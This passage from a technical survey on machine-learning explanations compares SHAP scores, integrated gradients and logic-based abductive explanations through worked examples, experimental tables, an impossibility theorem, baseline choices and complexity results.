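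SHAP scores describe how the prediction departs from the average output, which is 3/4 in the running example. Learning only that x2 is 1 rules out the low output of −1/2 and raises the expected output to 5/4, so x2 is a reasonable answer to why the output is above average. Relevance concerns whether the output could change if some features were free to vary, regardless of the average.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim also holds if "no influence" means that adding a feature to a group never changes the group's value. In the running example, x2 has influence in this sense because it changes the output from −1/2 to 3/2 when x1 is 0. It loses its influence only when x1 is 1. The critics hold x1 at its actual value when they judge x2, whereas a SHAP score also counts cases where x1 is free to vary.

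The critics are right that the converse of the claim is false, because a feature that scores 0 can still influence the prediction. Feature 1 scores 0, but changing it is the only way to change the prediction.

How much of the problem depends on the critics' assumption that all inputs are equally likely? Suppose instead that x1 is 1 with probability p and x2 is 1 with probability q, independently. The SHAP scores for f(1, 1) then become

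φ₁ = (1 − p)(1/2 − q) and φ₂ = (1 − p)(1 − q).

Feature 1 scores exactly 0 only if q is 1/2 (or if p is 1, when both scores are 0), so the zero in the running example is a coincidence. The wrong ranking occurs for a wider range of q, because feature 2 has the larger absolute score whenever q is below 3/4 and p is not 1. With p = 1/2 and q = 0.9, the scores are −0.2 and 0.05, so feature 1, the relevant feature, ranks first.

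Relevance, by contrast, does not depend on how likely an input is. A single counterexample makes a feature relevant, even if that input occurs once in a million cases or could never occur. Relevance is therefore useful to someone who needs a guarantee, but it doesn't show which features usually affect the model's predictions.

Correlated features are a problem even by the defenders' own standards. Suppose a model's output is x1, and x2 always has the same value as x1 in the data. Under Lundberg and Lee's definition, fixing x2 at 1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, exactly as fixing x1 does. Each feature then scores 1/4 for the input (1, 1), although the model never uses x2. Software that fills in absent features independently would give x2 a score of 0, but it would run the model on combinations that don't occur in the data.

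Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP by Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, who acknowledge its reported limitations but cite its "demonstrated effectiveness" and discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues reply that a method's popularity can't show that it is rigorous, and that the main conclusions of studies based on SHAP should be reassessed. They also reject the suggestion that domain experts could check the scores, because such checks are error-prone for complex models. Their criticism fully applies when the score itself is the evidence, but a discovery confirmed by an independent experiment does not need reassessing, because the score was only used to decide where to look.

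The dispute has reached database research. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which studies how much each fact in a database contributes to a query's answer, discusses the critique because its results may shed light on the problem, although the two settings differ substantially. In his invited conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Marques-Silva still calls rigorous explanation with SHAP "a myth".

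### Correcting the game

In work first released in 2024, Létoffé and colleagues trace all the reported faults to the value function, which assigns a worth to each group of features, and the critics no longer blame the Shapley value itself. Replacing the average with a single baseline doesn't help. With the baseline (0, 0) in the running example, the empty group is worth −1/2, x1 alone 1, x2 alone 3/2, and both together 1. The Shapley values are then 1/2 for x1 and 1 for x2, even though only x1 is relevant. Integrated gradients happen to agree with relevance here, with scores of 3/2 for x1 and 0 for x2. But the smooth function −1/2 + (3/2)x1 + 2x2 − 2x1x2 has the same four outputs, and its integrated gradients are 1/2 and 1, the same as the Shapley values.

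One possible repair is to define a group's value as the probability that the prediction stays the same when the features in the group are fixed. In the running example, this gives scores of 1/2 for x1 and 0 for x2. Létoffé and colleagues tested the repair on six small decision trees from their earlier critique, with 112 inputs in all. The ordinary SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of these inputs, and the modified version never did. The trees came from a collection of known bad cases, so the count of 43 doesn't indicate how often this happens in ordinary models. The repair also fails for the three-feature classifier above. That classifier's output is already 1 when the prediction stays the same and 0 when it changes, so the irrelevant feature keeps its score of −1/24.

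The version that the critics now recommend is stricter:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

In the running example, the groups {1} and {1, 2} have value 1, while {2} and the empty group have value 0. Feature 1 adds 1 whether it comes first or second, and feature 2 never adds anything. The corrected SHAP scores are therefore (1, 0).

The idea comes from the study of voting. In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik measured a voter's power by how often that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Here, a winning coalition is a set of features sufficient for the prediction. In the logic-based example, the pit viper prediction requires five particular features plus either the tail or the venom. If the seven relevant features are added in random order, the tail completes a sufficient set only when it comes sixth and the venom comes last,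 which has a probability of 1/42. The tail and the venom score about 0.02 each because either can replace the other, while the other five features score about 0.19 each, a difference that a plain list of relevant features would not show.

Létoffé and colleagues prove that a corrected score is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. They also prove that the scores stay the same if a group of features is instead given the value 1 whenever changing them can alter the prediction. The method works for classes that aren't numbers because it only checks whether two predictions agree. However, agreement with relevance was one of the requirements they set in advance for a value function, and they designed the corrected scores to meet it. The first proof therefore doesn't show whether relevance is the right test.

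Corrected scores also leave out the direction and size of a feature's effect on the output, as do the abductive explanations they are built on. They can be harder to compute than ordinary SHAP scores. For some kinds of logical circuit, fast algorithms exist for ordinary SHAP scores, but computing the corrected ones is NP-hard, which means a fast method is unlikely to exist.

The critics Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva have since pointed out a further shortcoming in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025). The all-or-nothing game gives every insufficient group of features a value of zero, even if one rules out far more counterexamples than another. They illustrate their alternative with a classifier that has three features, any two of which are sufficient for the prediction, so the corrected scores are 1/3 each. But the prediction changes for one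 input that differs only in features 1 and 2, four that differ only in 1 and 3, and two that differ only in 2 and 3. The new Shapley score divides each of these sets of counterexamples equally between the two features involved, since fixing either one would rule them out. Feature 3 gets half of 4 + 2, feature 1 half of 1 + 4 and feature 2 half of 1 + 2, so their shares of the total are 43%, 36% and 21%. The scores again reflect how many counterexamples there are as well as whether any exist.

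### Comparing SHAP with nuSHAP

In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) compared the SHAP tool with nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores, to find out how much the correction matters in practice. nuSHAP draws random orders of the features and counts how often adding each feature makes an insufficient group sufficient. Its settings aim for an error of at most 0.0015 with 98.5% probability. Proving sufficiency repeatedly for a large model would take too long, so nuSHAP only checks whether the prediction stays the same within a sample of inputs. To keep the comparison fair, it used the same inputs that SHAP had drawn.

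Marques-Silva and colleagues explained 50 predictions for each of ten tabular datasets, and 20 for a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They compared the two rankings of the features by rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives more weight to agreement near the top of the lists. Let A(d) be the share of features that the top d places of both lists have in common. Then

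RBO = (1 − p) × [A(1) + p·A(2) + p²·A(3) + …].

The constant p, called persistence, sets how quickly the weights fall. They chose p = 1/2, which gives the top place a weight of 1/2, the top two places together 1/4, the top three together 1/8, and so on, and they stopped after five places. Because SHAP scores can be negative, they ranked the scores twice, once with their signs and once by absolute value.

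| Dataset | Model | Features | Mean RBO, signed | Mean RBO, absolute | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | Logistic regression | 14 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| corral | Logistic regression | 6 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| iris | Decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6 | Decision tree | 6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| connect-4 | Nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
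| spambase | Nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| spectf | Nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| clean1 | Boosted trees | 166 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 | Boosted trees | 85 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| dna | Boosted trees | 180 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

Marques-Silva and colleagues see "essentially no correlation" between the two tools. That is a fair summary for MNIST, where no image scored above 0.06, and for several of the larger tables, but not for iris or mux6. They also find it surprising that RBO never reaches 1, but the cut-off probably explains this. The five weights add up to only 31/32, or 0.97, which is the highest value they report for mux6. Iris has only four features, so its weights add up to 15/16, or 0.94, which is also the highest value they report for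 it. Some of the rankings for these two datasets were therefore probably identical.

Moderate RBO values also need careful interpretation. Swapping the top two features in one of two identical five-feature lists lowers RBO from 0.97 to 0.47. Features that tie at 0 in nuSHAP have no natural order, which can lower RBO further. Established methods also disagree with each other. *Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning* (2020) compared SHAP's explainer for tree models with another tool, TreeInterpreter, and found a median RBO of 0.65 for the top five features.

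Ranking features by absolute score is the fairer comparison, since corrected scores can't be negative. A signed ranking puts a feature that strongly opposes the prediction at the bottom. On the dna data, switching to absolute values raised the mean from 0.17 to 0.43.

nuSHAP was faster on six of the eleven datasets, including MNIST, where an explanation took 49 seconds instead of 281. But it reused inputs that SHAP had already drawn, so its times may leave out the work of running the model on them.

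Low agreement with nuSHAP counts against SHAP only for someone who accepts sufficiency as the standard of importance. Marques-Silva and colleagues accept it and conclude that SHAP's rankings were misleading in almost all of their tests. For someone who wants to know why an output differs from the average, low agreement shows only that the two definitions often produce different lists. The claim that nuSHAP is guaranteed not to mislead needs qualifying, because a feature that is irrelevant within the sample may be relevant to the model. The experiment included only one deep network and 20 images, so it provides little evidence about deep learning.

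### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, challenges attribution scores without using abductive explanations. It examines what a score reveals about how small or moderate changes to one feature affect a prediction. A loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would raise the chance of approval, or a hospital whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. As an example of scores being used this way, the paper cites a study of cancer trials which concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measure of patient survival.

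The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

There are two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the interval of interest. For integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline, this means that the pixel isn't already close to black.
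- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose a user sees only the scores and must decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. The user has some lowest chance of being right among models whose output rises, and another among models whose output falls. By the theorem, these two chances add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin gives 1/2 + 1/2, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0, so in the worst case the scores are no better than random guessing. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as "changes" and "stays flat".

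A model with one feature shows the idea of the proof. By completeness, the integrated gradient is the output at x minus the output at the baseline. Let x = 1, let the baseline be 0, and compare the functions

f(x) = |x − 1/2| − 1/2 and g(x) = 1/2 − |x − 1/2|.

The functions f and g are both 0 at the baseline and at x = 1, so both get a score of 0. But around x = 1, f rises and g falls at the same rate. A function that is 0 everywhere also gets a score of 0, and it doesn't respond to the feature. In general, we can keep a model's behaviour near x the same and change the function elsewhere to give the score any chosen value. For many features, the proof starts with a model that depends on only one of them and extends the result by linearity.

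Any short summary of a complicated model must leave something out, so two different models can always share the same scores. Bilodeau and colleagues add that the models can differ in exactly the respect the user wants to test. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes scoring groups of features instead, calls the theorem unsurprising because a linear summary can't capture a highly nonlinear model. This underrates the result, since f and g have only two straight pieces each.

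The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that scores are wrong half the time on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a result about averages. They consider the functions axⁿ − x at the point x = 1, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. Under a condition on the baseline, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of change for between a quarter and a half of these functions.

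They then tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks, chose 20 test inputs, and moved one feature at a time up or down by as much as 10% of its range. They recorded whether higher values gave a higher output on average, and whether the output varied by an unusually large amount. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these results little better than chance in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets but failed on others. On images, every method was close to chance. The image results are harder to interpret because each feature was a single pixel, which rarely matters much alone, and the SHAP scores came from masking groups of pixels.

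The gradient's success on some tables fits the theory. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a small enough change, while complete and linear methods may not. The gradient depends only on the function near x, whereas methods that use a baseline also depend on its behaviour far from x. For larger changes, the gradient isn't guaranteed to be reliable either.

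### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then running the model on inputs relevant to it. In the running example, two queries are enough. Changing x1 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 3/2, and changing x2 to 0 leaves it at 1.

If a feature can take infinitely many values, a user can test a random sample of them. This works if there is a known limit L on how fast the output can change. An output that moves by at least ε somewhere can't return to its old value at once, so the change covers a whole stretch of values and a random test is likely to hit it. For one feature that may move by up to δ, Bilodeau and colleagues show that n queries detect such a change with a probability of at least

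1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

They never raise a false alarm if the output doesn't change at all. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a probability of 92%.

The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features can change together. For a watermark of ten pixels and the same values of L, ε and δ, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. In the worst case, the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this approach is impractical for a large region of an image unless the user knows more about the network's structure.

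## Which inputs an explanation should be tested against

In the running example, x2's SHAP score comes entirely from inputs where x1 is 0, so whether the score is appropriate depends on whether those inputs should count. All three families of methods involve this choice, because each explains an input by comparing it with others. Integrated gradients and some Shapley methods compare it with a baseline, other Shapley methods fill in absent features from data, and logic-based methods search a region for counterexamples. Only the plain gradient depends solely on how the network behaves in the immediate neighbourhood of the input.

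### Choosing a baseline

An explanation with a baseline answers the question "Why this output and not the one at the baseline?" instead of just "Why this output?" *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts this as an advantage, since an explicit baseline makes the question clear. The table gives the scores of x1 and x2 for the prediction f(1, 1) = 1 relative to four baselines. Baseline Shapley is the Shapley value computed by setting absent features to their baseline values.

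| Baseline | Output at baseline | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1/2 | (3/2, 0) | (1/2, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 3/2 | (−1/2, 0) | (−1/2, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1/4 | (3/4, 0) | (3/4, 0) |

With the baseline (0, 0), the two methods rank the features in opposite orders, because only Baseline Shapley evaluates the network at (0, 1), where the ReLU neuron is on. With the baseline (0, 1), only x1 changes, so it gets the whole difference of −1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), both scores are 0, although fixing x1 guarantees the prediction. This baseline already has x1 = 1, so neither method varies it.

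A feature that equals its baseline value always scores 0 in both methods, and Sundararajan and Najmi suggest making use of this. For example, when a bank refuses a loan, the baseline can match the applicant on age and other features the applicant can't change. Then only features the applicant could change, such as having a diploma, can get a nonzero score.

In images, the same property means that integrated gradients with a black baseline mostly fail to highlight dark objects, as *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) shows. The paper suggests that there may be no baseline that suits every input and stays close to the data.

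Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and has an output near zero. They note that a near-zero output alone is not enough, because an adversarial example, an image altered slightly to fool the network, can also produce one. With such a baseline, the scores would partly reflect the alteration.

Another common choice is the average input. For ImageNet this is a uniform grey image, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. In the running example it is (1/2, 1/2), which never occurs if the features are 0 or 1. The network outputs 1/4 on this input, but its average output over the four possible inputs is 3/4, so "compared with the average" could refer to either value.

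*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* used the average as the baseline for a network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solutions circle two lobes. All three variables got low scores near the centre, partly because integrated gradients multiply each average derivative by the feature's distance from the baseline. The paper also warns that an average state that never occurs may be a bad baseline for a model trained only on states that do occur.

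Changing the path can keep the comparison closer to real inputs. Blur Integrated Gradients, for example, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and sharpens it step by step. This avoids starting from a black image, but a pixel's score no longer has its original meaning, because the steps change the sharpness of the whole image rather than the brightness of individual pixels.

### Filling in absent features

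SHAP scores average over many inputs instead of using a single baseline, and this average can be taken in several ways. A conditional value function averages only over inputs that agree with the fixed features, while an interventional one fills in the other features without regard to the fixed ones. Both give the same scores if the features are independent.

To see how they differ otherwise, suppose that x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, and that (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common. The network stays the same. One can draw the absent features together from a real example or draw each one separately, so there are three sets of scores:

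| How absent features are filled in | Neither fixed | x1 fixed | x2 fixed | Both fixed | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (3/8, 3/8) |
| Together, from a random example | 1/4 | 1 | 5/4 | 1 | (1/4, 1/2) |
| Each separately | 3/4 | 1 | 5/4 | 1 | (0, 1/4) |

The conditional scores are equal because learning either feature reveals the other. Both interventional versions use the output of 3/2 at (0, 1), an input that never occurs. Drawing the features separately also changes the average output from 1/4 to 3/4, which changes the total to be divided.

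*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) makes a causal argument for the interventional version. A model's inputs are the causes of its output, so to find the effect of some of them, one should fix those at their actual values and let the others vary as they usually do. Conditioning would also change how the others vary, even though setting one input to a model doesn't change the rest.

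This argument concerns the model's inputs, not the real-world quantities they describe. More education might raise a person's income, so intervening on education would change both. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) therefore treats the usual method, which ignores such effects, as a special case of a more general interventional one.

In practice, the conditional and interventional approaches have often been conflated. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) points out that Lundberg and Lee define SHAP scores conditionally but approximate them with the interventional version. Anyone who reads a SHAP score therefore needs to know which version the software computed.

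### Credit for features the model never uses

Sundararajan and Najmi show that conditional scores can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Suppose a model takes features x and y but outputs y². Nearly all the data are split evenly between (x, y) = (1, 1) and (1, 2), and a tiny share is at (5, 5). For the input (5, 5), the output is 25, while the average output is about 2.5. Fixing either feature at 5 leaves only this input, so each feature gets half the difference, or about 11.25. An auditor checking whether the model ignores x would wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

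Conditional Shapley scores can also misstate the direction of an effect. Suppose the output is 100x + y, and the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. The score of y is about −7.9 at (1, 1) and 16.1 at (1, 0), so raising y lowers its score even though it always raises the output. This happens because y = 0 occurs only when x = 1, so the score of y at (1, 0) includes part of the large effect of x.

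The problem gets worse when features are continuous, since two examples rarely share exactly the same value. If every value in an input is unique in the data, fixing any one feature leaves only that input. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi tested this on a linear model that predicts the progress of diabetes from ten features but uses only three of them. The other seven also got nonzero conditional scores. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical scores.

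One remedy is to treat nearby values as equal. Sundararajan and Najmi tried widths of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations and got different scores, with no clear way to choose between them. Another remedy is to train a second network to predict the first one's output from some of the features. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) proves that a second network that fits the training data perfectly only reproduces the averages over matching examples, so it has the same fault. Strong regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits its data, can prevent this, but the scores then depend on the strength of the regularisation.

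Crediting a feature the model doesn't use can be useful, however. Suppose a lender removes ethnicity from a model but keeps postcode, which is closely correlated with it. If an auditor includes ethnicity among the scored features, interventional scores give it 0, while conditional scores can show that it still predicts the decisions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this choice as a "catch-22". Computing conditional scores requires a model of how the features are related, while computing interventional scores requires running the network on inputs unlike any it was trained on.

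### Hiding behaviour in unrealistic inputs

Training doesn't determine a network's outputs on unrealistic inputs, so interventional scores can depend on arbitrary outputs. In the example where x1 and x2 are always equal, suppose a developer changes the output at (0, 1) from 3/2 to −1/2. No test on real data would detect the change, because (0, 1) never occurs. But if the explainer fills in absent features together from a random example, the scores change from (1/4, 1/2) to (3/4, 0), so x2 no longer gets any credit. The conditional scores stay at 3/8 each.

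Yeh and colleagues describe how a dishonest developer could hide a model's bias from an explainer. The model can make biased predictions for real people but harmless ones for the artificial mixtures that the explainer creates, so the explainer's scores make it look unbiased.

Changes to a model's output on rare inputs can also alter conditional scores. An input may be very rare overall but common among the inputs that share an unusual value with the one being explained, so it has a large effect on the average once that value is fixed. Yeh and colleagues prove that another value function, which uses both the model's output and the likelihood of each combination of features, resists such changes. It needs a good estimate of those likelihoods, and it does not satisfy some of the axioms that Sundararajan and Najmi proposed.

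There is still a case for testing explanations against unrealistic inputs, because an explanation limited to past data can't distinguish two networks that agree on all of that data but differ at (0, 1). The difference will matter if (0, 1) ever occurs.

### Explanations that hold within a distance

An ordinary abductive explanation covers every input that the features' domains allow. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, object that this is neither necessary nor realistic. One way to narrow the guarantee is to cover only inputs near the original. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, define a set S of features as sufficient within distance ε of an input v if

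for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, and the distance from x to v is at most ε, then x and v get the same prediction.

A distance-restricted explanation is such a set from which no feature can be dropped. The distance may be measured as the largest change in any one feature, the sum of the changes, or the number of features that change.

Suppose the features in the running example can take any value from 0 to 1, the tolerance is 1/4, and distance is the larger of the changes in the two features. Within 0.1 of (1, 1), both features are at least 0.9, so the neuron is off and the output lies between 0.85 and 1. No feature has to be fixed, so the explanation is the empty set. Within 0.2, x1 can fall to 0.8, which lowers the output to 0.7, outside the tolerance. Feature 1 must then be fixed, and fixing it alone is sufficient. The explanation changes from the empty set to {1} at a distance of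 1/6.

Huang and Marques-Silva give an example in which the distance matters more. Their classifier has three real-valued features and predicts class 1 if x1 is between 0 and 2 and 4x1 is at least x2 + x3. For the input (1, 1, 1), the only unrestricted explanation is {1, 2, 3}, because a large enough x2 or x3 changes the class. If the changes can add up to at most 1, then x2 + x3 can't exceed 3, so fixing x1 at 1 keeps the class the same and {1} is enough.

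#### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example for an input is another input that the classifier assigns to a different class. The classifier is robust at an input, up to distance ε, if there are no adversarial examples within ε. A distance-restricted explanation is a minimal set of features that, when held fixed, rules out every adversarial example within ε. This set is empty exactly when the classifier is robust at that input up to ε.

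The features that change in an adversarial example also form a weak contrastive explanation, which contains a minimal one. If distance is the number of changed features, the smallest contrastive explanation has as many features as an attacker must change. This follows from the correspondence in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023).

The link to robustness is useful because researchers had already built many tools for testing it. The deletion algorithm can use such a tool as its verifier if the tool can hold chosen features fixed, reports only genuine adversarial examples, and finds one whenever one exists. If the tool runs out of time while checking a feature, Huang and Marques-Silva keep that feature. The resulting explanation is still sufficient but may contain unnecessary features.

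#### How the distance changes the explanation

A larger distance allows more counterexamples, so fewer sets of features are sufficient and the smallest explanation cannot shrink. The number of explanations can rise or fall. Suppose the prediction at (1, 1) changes at (1/2, 1/2), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Within a distance of 1/2, the only counterexample is (1/2, 1/2), and fixing either feature rules it out, so there are two explanations. Within a distance of 1, both features must be fixed, so there is only one. Huang and Marques-Silva give this example, although it contradicts their remark that the number of abductive explanations never falls as the distance grows.

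In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on networks that add up the outputs of small subnetworks, one for each feature. They rescaled the features to a common range and computed the smallest explanation for up to 50 predictions per dataset, leaving out trivial cases such as explanations containing every feature. The table shows the average number of features per explanation.

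| Dataset | Features | Within 0.1 | Within 0.2 | Within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 4.45 | 6.29 | 9.76 |
| Credit | 20 | 1.79 | 2.80 | 3.76 |
| Home-loan applications (FICO) | 23 | 2.77 | 3.88 | 5.59 |

For the home loans, raising the distance from 0.1 to 0.5 doubled the length of the explanation. An explanation may therefore be short only because someone chose a small distance.

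Wu and colleagues show this effect on an image of a handwritten 0. If every pixel varies by at most 1% of its range, the prediction can't change, so no pixel belongs to the explanation. At 5% some pixels must stay fixed to guarantee the prediction, and more must at 10% and 100%. They suggest colouring each pixel by the distance at which it enters the explanation, so that the user doesn't have to choose one distance in advance.

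Inputs within a small distance of the original can still be unrealistic. Changing every pixel independently by up to 5% produces speckled images that no camera would take. Moving a digit a few pixels to the side is an ordinary change, but it falls far outside the 5% limit because it turns some pixels from black to white. For features that are either 0 or 1, any limit below 1 on the largest change allows no change at all, so every explanation is empty.

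Readers also have to check which kind of guarantee a paper offers. *FAME* (2026) uses "abductive explanation" for the distance-restricted kind, whereas Marques-Silva uses it for the kind that covers all inputs.

### Allowing exceptions

A probabilistic explanation allows some counterexamples as long as they are unlikely. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues define it by a threshold δ, which here is a probability and not a tolerance for the output. A set S is sufficient if

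Pr(f(z) = f(x) given that z_S = x_S) ≥ δ,

where x is the input to explain and z is a random input. With δ = 0.95, the prediction may change for up to 5% of the inputs that share the fixed features. If δ is 1, only exceptions with zero probability are allowed.

This relaxation loses a useful property called monotonicity. With an ordinary abductive explanation, fixing another feature never breaks the guarantee, because it only removes inputs from the set the guarantee covers. The relaxed guarantee can break, because removing inputs can raise the share of exceptions among those that remain.

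The running example shows this if we turn it into a classifier that predicts "yes" when the output is at most 1. Let the features be 0 or 1 and all four inputs equally likely. The classifier predicts "yes" for (1, 1) and every other input except (0, 1), where the output is 3/2. With nothing fixed, the probability of "yes" is 3/4. Fixing x2 at 1 leaves (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the probability falls to 1/2. Fixing x1 at 1 instead raises it to 1.

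With a threshold of 0.7, the empty set is therefore sufficient, but {2} is not. Suppose the deletion algorithm starts with {1, 2} and tries to free feature 1. The probability would be 1/2, so it keeps the feature. It then frees feature 2 and stops with {1}. This set isn't minimal, because feature 1 could now be freed. The algorithm tries each feature only once, which guarantees a minimal set only if a feature that can't be freed at one step can't be freed later.

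Testing features one at a time does not always find a subset-minimal probabilistic explanation, since it may be possible to free two features together but neither alone. Bassan and colleagues note that finding such an explanation is NP-hard even for decision trees, whereas finding an ordinary subset-minimal one takes polynomial time. They prove that the probability becomes monotone again if it is averaged over all the inputs one might explain, because knowing one more feature can be misleading about a particular input but not on average.

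The probability also depends on an assumed distribution of inputs, so the choice between independent and realistic draws arises again. Every exception counts equally toward the threshold, whether the error is harmless or dangerous.

### Constraints and samples

Explicit rules can also exclude impossible inputs. A constrained explanation has to hold only for inputs that satisfy the rules. The pit viper's explanation included "no feathers" and "no legs". If we add the rule that every animal with feathers has legs, "no legs" already excludes feathers, so the explanation needs five features instead of six.

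A rule can also lead to an explanation that contains a feature the model never uses. Suppose a model's output is x1 and the rule is that x1 and x2 are always equal. Fixing x2 at 1 then forces x1 to be 1, so {2} is an abductive explanation of the prediction for (1, 1), alongside {1}. Logic-based explanations thus have the same trade-off as conditional Shapley values, because restricting them to realistic inputs can credit a feature that is only correlated with one the model uses. The guarantee also covers only inputs that satisfy the rules, so a real input that breaks a rule can be a counterexample that the solver did not check.

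A sample-based explanation requires only that the prediction stay the same for every input in a given sample, such as the training data, that has the same values for the fixed features. It needs no rules and no access to the network's formula. Létoffé and colleagues present it as a rigorous alternative to Anchors, and nuSHAP uses the same idea to estimate corrected SHAP scores.

The definition is exact, but its guarantee covers only inputs in the sample. Suppose a sample from the running example contains (0, 0), (1, 0) and the input being explained, (1, 1). No other input in the sample has x2 = 1, so the set {2} counts as an explanation, although (0, 1) is a counterexample in the full model. Continuous features make this worse. If no other patient in the sample has the same blood pressure, that value alone counts as an explanation of any prediction for the patient. Sundararajan and Najmi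 found another form of this fault in conditional scores.

### All possible inputs or realistic ones?

The case for testing explanations against all possible inputs is strongest in safety work and audits. A deployed network may encounter faulty sensors, unusual patients or deliberate attacks, and past data don't show which. Wu and colleagues give the example of a skin-disease model whose explanation includes only the patient's lesions. If patients with the same lesions but a different skin tone get a different diagnosis, the explanation is wrong and may hide a bias. When the data include few patients with that skin tone, a sample-based explanation could miss the problem, and a probabilistic one could allow it as an exception. An explanation that holds for all inputs would have to include skin tone.

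Such an explanation is also harder to manipulate. It can't leave out a necessary feature, however the developer has made the model behave on other inputs, a guarantee that interventional SHAP scores don't provide.

The drawback is that absurd counterexamples count as much as plausible ones, as with the long explanations of handwritten digits. Readers can't tell from the explanation which kind made it long.

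Realistic inputs make more sense for someone who wants to understand an actual decision. A refused applicant has little use for a counterexample with an income of zero and a large mortgage approved last week. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a similar argument from risk management, that interventional scores evaluate a model where there are no data and can give implausibly large credit to highly correlated features. But an explanation limited to realistic inputs depends on an estimate of what is realistic, usually from past data. It is therefore least reliable for unusual people and events, which those data cover worst.

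Logic-based methods allow a compromise in which the user decides whether each counterexample the verifier finds could occur. If it could not, the user can add a rule that excludes it and run the search again. Each exclusion is an explicit assumption that others can check. This works best for tables with a few dozen meaningful columns, because nobody can write down rules that separate natural photographs from all other arrangements of pixels.

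## The cost of guarantees on deep networks

Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and integrated gradients usually repeats this 20 to 300 times. But the time needed to compute exact Shapley values or logic-based explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features or neurons. Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no algorithm can avoid this for every network.

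### Five complexity classes

Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the time to solve them grows with their size. Five classes matter here:

- A polynomial-time problem has an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.
- An NP problem is a yes-or-no question for which a computer can quickly check evidence for "yes". The hardest of these are NP-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard.
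- A co-NP problem is a yes-or-no question for which a computer can quickly check evidence for "no".
- A #P problem asks how many solutions exist, not just whether there is one.
- A Σ₂ᵖ problem asks whether some choice works against every possible response, such as a chess move that wins whatever the opponent does next.

The table compares a decision tree with a ReLU network. Bassan and colleagues review the results for smallest explanations, among others, in *Unifying Formal Explanations*.

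| Task | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No useful gradient | One backward pass |
| All SHAP scores, if features are independent | Polynomial time | #P-hard |
| Deciding whether a set of fixed features allows a counterexample | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| One subset-minimal abductive explanation | Polynomial time | One NP-complete query per feature |
| A smallest abductive explanation | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
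| A smallest contrastive explanation | Polynomial time | NP-hard |

These are worst-case results. A particular network can be much easier, and the practical methods below depend on that.

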